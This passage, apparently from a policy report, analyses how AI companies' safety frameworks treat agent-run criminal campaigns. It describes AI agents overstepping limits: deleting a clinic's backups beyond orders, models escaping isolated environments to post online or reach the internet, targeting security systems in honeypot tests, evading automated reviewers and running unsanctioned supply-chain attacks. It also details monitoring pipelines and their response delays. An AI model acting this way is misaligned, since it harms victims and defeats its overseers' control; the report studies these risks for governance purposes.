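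Anthropic's broad definition of misalignment would also cover the break-in. But the theft of a price list would not affect Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk, so the policy would require no particular response.

A manager who tells an agent to get the prices "whatever it takes" may hope that it will break in, while keeping the option of blaming the software. The agent could act identically if the manager had no such hope, so an investigator would have to look at what the manager did afterwards, such as whether they saw where the prices came from and asked for more.

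At least one similar case has occurred inside OpenAI. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, staff were using the model internally, and OpenAI restored access some weeks later. Posting to GitHub is not normally a crime, but the model exceeded its permissions during internal deployment, where OpenAI's misalignment safeguards could apply if the model was rated High and in large-scale use.

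### When an agent exceeds a criminal order

An agent can also go further than a criminal wants. Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to copy a clinic's records and leave everything else alone. The agent copies the records, but it also deletes the backups to put more pressure on the clinic to pay. The theft is misuse, but the deletion is misalignment because neither the extortionist nor the AI company wanted it.

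The agent is misaligned because it caused harm beyond what even the extortionist intended, not because it disobeyed. Refusing to steal the records would also have been disobedience, and the developer would have welcomed it. Banning the extortionist would stop that customer, but the model might still delete data while working for somebody else.

OpenAI's framework can cover both parts of this attack, because staff assess the risks of the same hacking ability separately for malicious users and misaligned models. Google DeepMind would have to use both sections of its framework. The theft would count towards its Critical level for cyber only as evidence that the model could do severe harm, while the deletion might be evidence that the model was hard to control. Under Anthropic's policy, the theft would not count, but the deletion might be evidence of a dangerous tendency.

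The clause on unsupervised attacks in California's law probably wouldn't apply to the theft if the extortionist approved each step. It might apply to the deletion, which nobody approved, if the deletion caused enough damage. The EU's categories would put the whole attack under cyber offence, and perhaps also under loss of control if the extortionist could no longer stop the agent.

An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model exceeded an order during a test, without causing harm. A researcher challenged it to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. KQED reports that the model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. Only that last step was unauthorised, since the researcher had asked for the escape.

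An investigator would need much the same evidence whether the original goal was lawful or criminal.

| What the investigator needs to know | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for and what limits they set | The full conversation and any standing instructions | Shows whether the agent exceeded its orders |
| Whether the agent knew it was crossing a limit | Its written reasoning and a complete record of its actions | Separates misalignment from a mistake |
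| What the person saw, approved and used afterwards | Approval logs and later messages | May reveal a hidden criminal aim, and helps to settle who supervised the attack |
| Whether anyone else gave the agent instructions | Web pages, files and messages from other agents | An outsider may have hijacked the agent, which would be misuse by the outsider |
| Whether the model would do it again for someone else | Repeated tests of the model and a search of its training data | Shows whether banning the user would be enough |

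METR has asked for similar access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. An AI company could provide all of this for its own experiments. But it may have kept no records of customers' work, and a customer may have done part of that work with another company's model.

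METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and how much it did to hide this. These measures work well for the price list and the deleted backups, but they would miss an ordered attack because an agent that does exactly what a criminal wants stays within the user's intended scope.

### Tests of whether agents stay within their task

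OpenAI based its honeypot tests for Astra on the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI says Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

That is a large improvement, but a score of zero does not rule out some risk. For example, if a model makes no attempts in 300 independent tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 agents would make about 100 attempts, and in July one agent's message was enough to start the board on which the others organised. OpenAI does not give the number of tests in its announcement. It had also worked on the specific failures behind the July attack, so Astra may do less well in very different situations.

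Another test used office work. Each trial began just after an automated reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This test is closer to the sales manager's case than the hacking test is, because the original task doesn't involve hacking. But the model in this test learns exactly where the limit is from the reviewer's refusal, while the manager's agent would have to recognise the limit for itself.

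OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks in Codex, which are more realistic than a trap built to tempt the model. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra still misbehaved on some tasks. The announcement doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour for either model.

All of these tests start with a legitimate task, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave when working for a criminal. To find out, researchers would have to get a model to accept an unlawful order with a clear limit, then count how often it exceeded the limit.

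## Whether the separation leaves agent-run campaigns uncovered

None of the three frameworks lists agent-run misuse as a separate risk, so whether they cover it depends on how one reads their existing thresholds. Three answers are plausible: the thresholds already cover these campaigns, the companies rightly leave most of them to other rules, or the frameworks have a gap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents support the first two. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for the third, though critics have argued for parts of it.

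### Three answers

The wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds is the best evidence that the campaigns are already in scope. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal, and doesn't specify whose goal it must be. When it gave Astra that rating, OpenAI described a model that could exploit flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Scale also counts toward the High threshold, which a model reaches by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", as Stein-Perlman quotes it in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. An agent that lets one criminal run twenty attacks at once would remove such a bottleneck.

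On this view, distinguishing malicious users from misaligned models does no harm, because OpenAI does so only after it has identified a dangerous ability. A similar argument could apply to Google DeepMind's cyber level, which measures how much harm a model adds. But the argument applies only to abilities that have a threshold, so it doesn't cover most fraud under OpenAI's framework or hacking under Anthropic's.

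OpenAI and Anthropic both defend leaving lesser harms out of their frameworks, though neither was writing specifically about agent-run campaigns. OpenAI reserves its framework for severe harm and deals with the rest through other rules, as it did with persuasion. Anthropic argues that a short list of threats leads to more robust safeguards. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping cyber operations, but GovAI speculates that the company now considers them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman considers misuse "relatively low-stakes" when the developer can withdraw the model.

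The argument for a gap is that a typical campaign does moderate damage, but agents let criminals repeat it many times. A company that looks for single catastrophes may never respond to this, however large the total damage becomes. A threshold for autonomy could have covered these campaigns, since autonomy is what allows the repetition, but all three companies have dropped replication as a trigger and none has replaced it with general autonomy.

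Mowshowitz made the point about autonomy in 2025, when he objected to OpenAI's reclassification. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, make a similar point to the one about totals in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They warn that risk can keep rising if a company never defines how much of it is acceptable. Neither they nor Mowshowitz apply these points to agent-run misuse.

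### How replication stopped being a trigger

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies stopped treating autonomous replication as a sufficient reason for stronger safeguards.

| Company | Date | What replaced the threshold | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A checkpoint that led to more testing, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026 | Replication at the levels it first considered did not need the next set of safeguards |
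| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Levels for deceptive alignment | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A Research Category with no threshold | The threat model was not mature enough |

The companies' different reasons suggest that they did not share one theory of why replication was a bad trigger. But all three have thresholds for automated AI research, so they still watch for models that could speed up their own development, and none has a threshold for an operation that pays for itself and keeps going, whether it serves a criminal or the model.

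This loss matters less for agent-run misuse than it first appears, because the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not have shown that a model had reached the original replication thresholds, even if those thresholds had still applied. No agent in these campaigns is known to have copied itself or earned the money for its own servers. Criminals supplied the accounts, some of them stolen.

Anthropic's later checkpoint was a better match, because a model reached it by completing software tasks that take two to eight hours. This measured the ability to work alone for a long time, which the criminals did rely on. But a model that reached the checkpoint needed further tests and better security for its weights, not new protections against criminal customers. None of the three companies had a threshold under which general autonomy triggered safeguards against misuse, so the gap, if there is one, is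 older than the 2025 changes.

### Counting harm by event or in total

Suppose a moderate campaign costs its victims $10 million, roughly what the 2025 extortion might have raised if every victim had paid. The table shows how many campaigns of various sizes it would take to reach OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, about $200 billion, and California's $1 billion threshold.

| Loss per campaign | Campaigns that add up to $200 billion | Campaigns per day, if spread over a year | Campaigns that add up to $1 billion |
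|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 200,000 | 548 | 1,000 |
| $10 million | 20,000 | 55 | 100 |
| $100 million | 2,000 | 5 or 6 | 10 |

California requires the $1 billion to come from a single incident, so 100 separate campaigns would not count there.

Losses from known AI-enabled crime are probably far below OpenAI's figure. If each of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse had caused a $10 million loss, the total would be $8.3 billion, or about 4% of the low end of that figure. Most of the accounts probably caused much less, though Anthropic could count only the ones it caught.

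There are good reasons to treat one huge loss as worse than many small ones with the same total. Banks, insurers and hospitals can absorb losses spread over time that would overwhelm them if they all came in one day. A series of smaller attacks also gives people time to respond. At 55 campaigns a day, somebody would almost certainly notice within the first week, after 385 campaigns and about $3.9 billion in losses, only 2% of OpenAI's minimum.

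But people may notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Attackers who run open models have no account that can be suspended.

Campos and colleagues want each developer to set a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity over a period of time. By this measure, a 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion attack has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, the same as 200 campaigns a year that are certain to happen and together cause $10 million of harm each. A developer that guards against the large attack but ignores the smaller campaigns needs a reason for treating equal expected losses differently. The extra shock to society from the large attack may be a good reason, but the developer should then say how much weight it gives to that shock.

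But some risk tolerances don't add up small harms. When severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues would let a developer set a maximum yearly probability for a particular scenario, such as a model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which limits how often disasters happen rather than the total of minor injuries.

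OpenAI does add up harms in its definition of autonomous replication, but a model that met that definition would trigger no safeguards.

How a company counts harm also affects which safeguards are good enough. Suppose a monitoring system stops 95% of attacks. Out of 20,000 campaigns that would each do $10 million in damage, 1,000 would still succeed, and total losses would fall from $200 billion to $10 billion. Against a single attack that could do $200 billion in damage, the same system leaves a one-in-twenty chance of losing the whole amount.

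OpenAI plans to use the number of jailbreaks found in past releases as evidence of safety. Stein-Perlman thinks this makes sense if the worry is a hundred teams misusing a model, but not if misuse by even one team would be unacceptable. Monitoring and bans therefore suit moderate campaigns better than catastrophic ones. This supports leaving moderate campaigns to usage policies, if companies enforce them well.

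### Whether the same safeguards stop users and agents

Refusals, identity checks and bans work against hostile users, so they do little about an agent that breaks into a system while doing a harmless task. Monitoring an agent's actions is more widely useful, since password theft looks much the same whether the user or the agent decided on it.

In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

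OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is fast enough to interrupt some attacks, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to gain full control of one company's cloud systems. But a faster agent could finish before anyone stopped it.

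OpenAI built this system for training and testing, where it knows what each agent is supposed to do. By November, the company was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Outside customers are harder to monitor because a break-in may be a security test that the target has paid for. In 2025, the extortionist and the espionage group both claimed to be running such tests.

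Safeguards against misaligned models are less useful against criminals. Isolating OpenAI's research computers does not stop a customer from misusing an agent elsewhere. Alignment training helps against both misuse and misalignment only if the model learns not to break into strangers' systems even when its user asks it to.

Test results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that progress on one kind of harm does not guarantee progress on the other. Astra did well in OpenAI's refusal and honeypot tests, but in September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the target relies on.

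The simulations may not reflect ordinary use, and the rate could be low even though it is higher than for earlier models. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat better refusals, or good behaviour in one company's honeypots, as evidence that a model will stay within its task everywhere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are right to require separate evidence about users and models in their frameworks, even though much of the monitoring can serve both purposes.

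### Whether the 2025 reasons for not tracking autonomy still hold

OpenAI's claim that its threat models were too immature is now much harder to defend in the case of Long-range Autonomy. Real campaigns have shown how criminals use this capability, and testers can measure at least part of it.

AISI's strongest evidence, published on 1 December 2026, comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with better security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

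*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

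In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported at the time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, but even that would be a large advance over eight months.

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, on a network that nobody was actively defending. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular reports that the average success rate on a test of complete attacks, which required planning and recovery from failures, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges in a separate test that used real software and hardware.

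At the AISI runs' cost of $168 each, 20,000 break-ins would take about $3.4 million in model usage, and an operation running 35 at a time could finish in a year. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded against real defenders, the cost would be about $336 million, still little compared with $200 billion in losses. But breaking into a network doesn't by itself cause a $10 million loss. Criminals would still have to find suitable victims, turn the access into money and avoid arrest, and these steps would probably limit them more than the price of the model.

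OpenAI could reply that these results support its existing framework, since hacking is already a Tracked Category and AISI says its findings support the Critical rating that OpenAI gave both models. This is a good reply for hacking, but it doesn't cover an agent that runs scams for months without hacking anyone. Such an agent would be harder to test because a realistic trial would need victims.

OpenAI has also found that long tasks create problems that shorter tests miss. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the long-running model that OpenAI paused in July. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI built new tests from what it had learned. If it can do this for a model it uses internally, it can probably define a first threshold for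 Long-range Autonomy too.

The evidence on replication is weaker. AISI's measurements from 2023 to 2025 predate both Astra models, and Zero Energy tested hacking rather than replication. Its results suggest that a model might be able to take over computers to run on, but it would also have to steal its own weights to copy itself fully. A criminal's agents could avoid this by using stolen accounts to start more copies on the developer's servers, until the developer or the accounts' owners noticed.

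Either way, the operation would need to survive long enough to do severe harm, and no public evidence shows that it could. OpenAI therefore still has a reasonable case for not tracking replication, but not for leaving new models untested for it.

### Whether usage policies are an adequate substitute

A usage policy tells users what they may not do, while a safety framework describes what the developer will do. This difference matters before a model is released. OpenAI says it will publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model and, for major deployments, explain why it is releasing the model. It also tests how its models handle fraudulent requests, but no level of skill at fraud requires the company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

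Disclosure is less regular too. Anthropic must publish its Risk Reports on a schedule, whereas its threat intelligence reports cover only cases it selects. They don't include the total number of campaigns, an estimate of how many Anthropic missed, or the amount victims lost. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the usage policy is keeping moderate harm under control.

The difference in accountability is smaller. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, according to GovAI. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees decisions under the Preparedness Framework. But these companies mostly judge themselves. GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

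OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations in 2023, but Stein-Perlman says it ignored that commitment. It now arranges outside evaluations only if it thinks a release warrants them. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company will involve outsiders "as needed". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Moving fraud or moderate hacking into a framework would therefore bring earlier testing and more regular disclosure, but not much more independent scrutiny.

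Usage policies apply to harm of any size, and staff can respond to a new kind of scam without first agreeing on a threshold. Their main weakness is that a developer can't ban someone who runs another company's open model.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require security measures from users, developers, services that host models, and businesses that offer AI products. These requirements might make resold access and poorly secured accounts harder to exploit. Neither they nor any developer's safety framework would have much effect on a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

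### Four possible changes and their costs

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, and could address these problems in the new version. The table shows whether four possible changes would cover the cases described earlier.

| Change | Hacking campaigns of 2025 and 2026 | Dating fraud | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
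| Threshold for total harm | Yes, if similar campaigns add up to enough | Yes, if similar frauds add up to enough | Only as one incident in a larger total |
| Tracked autonomy category | Yes, if the agents needed little direction | Possibly | Yes |
| Sorting by supervision | Only the loosely supervised ones | Probably | Yes |
| Lower level for cyber harm | Yes | No | Yes |

A threshold for total harm deals most directly with many moderate campaigns, but it is the hardest to put into practice because developers would have to predict the total before release. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would need to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a certain amount. Their example is a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of deploying malware in a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The developer could then test the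 model on those tasks.

This would take a lot of expert time, and the estimates would rest on poor data because victims often keep their losses secret. Developers would also need to agree on how to share responsibility. If five companies' models each contributed to $40 billion in losses, the $200 billion total would reach OpenAI's minimum, although no company would have reached it alone. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately have that responsibility. They would also halt development when a company can't meet the required level of control, so a mistaken estimate could be very expensive.

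A tracked autonomy category would be easier to test and could cover fraud. OpenAI would have to set separate thresholds for Long-range Autonomy and attach safeguards against misuse, in addition to the misalignment report it now lists as a possible response. The main difficulty is that customers want autonomous agents for ordinary work, so most new frontier models might soon cross the threshold. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

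High costs also give a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy, according to GovAI. OpenAI could reduce the cost by requiring stronger safeguards only when a model combines autonomy with a specific harmful skill, such as defrauding people on a large scale, but it would then have to develop a test for that skill.

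If developers sorted cases by supervision, as California does, they could test models by recording how often a person has to help during an attack. But in real campaigns, developers often can't see what the person is doing outside their products. Criminals could also approve a few steps to make an attack look supervised. The larger problem is that a company might neglect closely supervised attacks, which can do just as much harm, and no longer know whether to ban a user or retrain a model. Supervision would be more useful as an extra measurement within each category than as a replacement for intent.

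Adding a lower level for cyber harm would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. Google DeepMind already has Tracked levels for significant harm in other areas, so it could add one for hacking without changing the rest of its framework. Anthropic would first have to put cyber misuse back into its policy. OpenAI needs the change least, since its High threshold already covers automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A lower level could still cover mass attacks on weakly defended ones.

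The companies would have to define "significant" more clearly than Google DeepMind has. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* already criticises the vague boundary between significant and severe harm for CBRN. They would also have to keep the safeguards proportionate, because classifiers that block attackers also obstruct people trying to fix the same flaws. Anthropic's tiered access for vetted professionals reduces this problem, but it requires checking who they are. The companies would still need another way to deal with fraud that involves no hacking.
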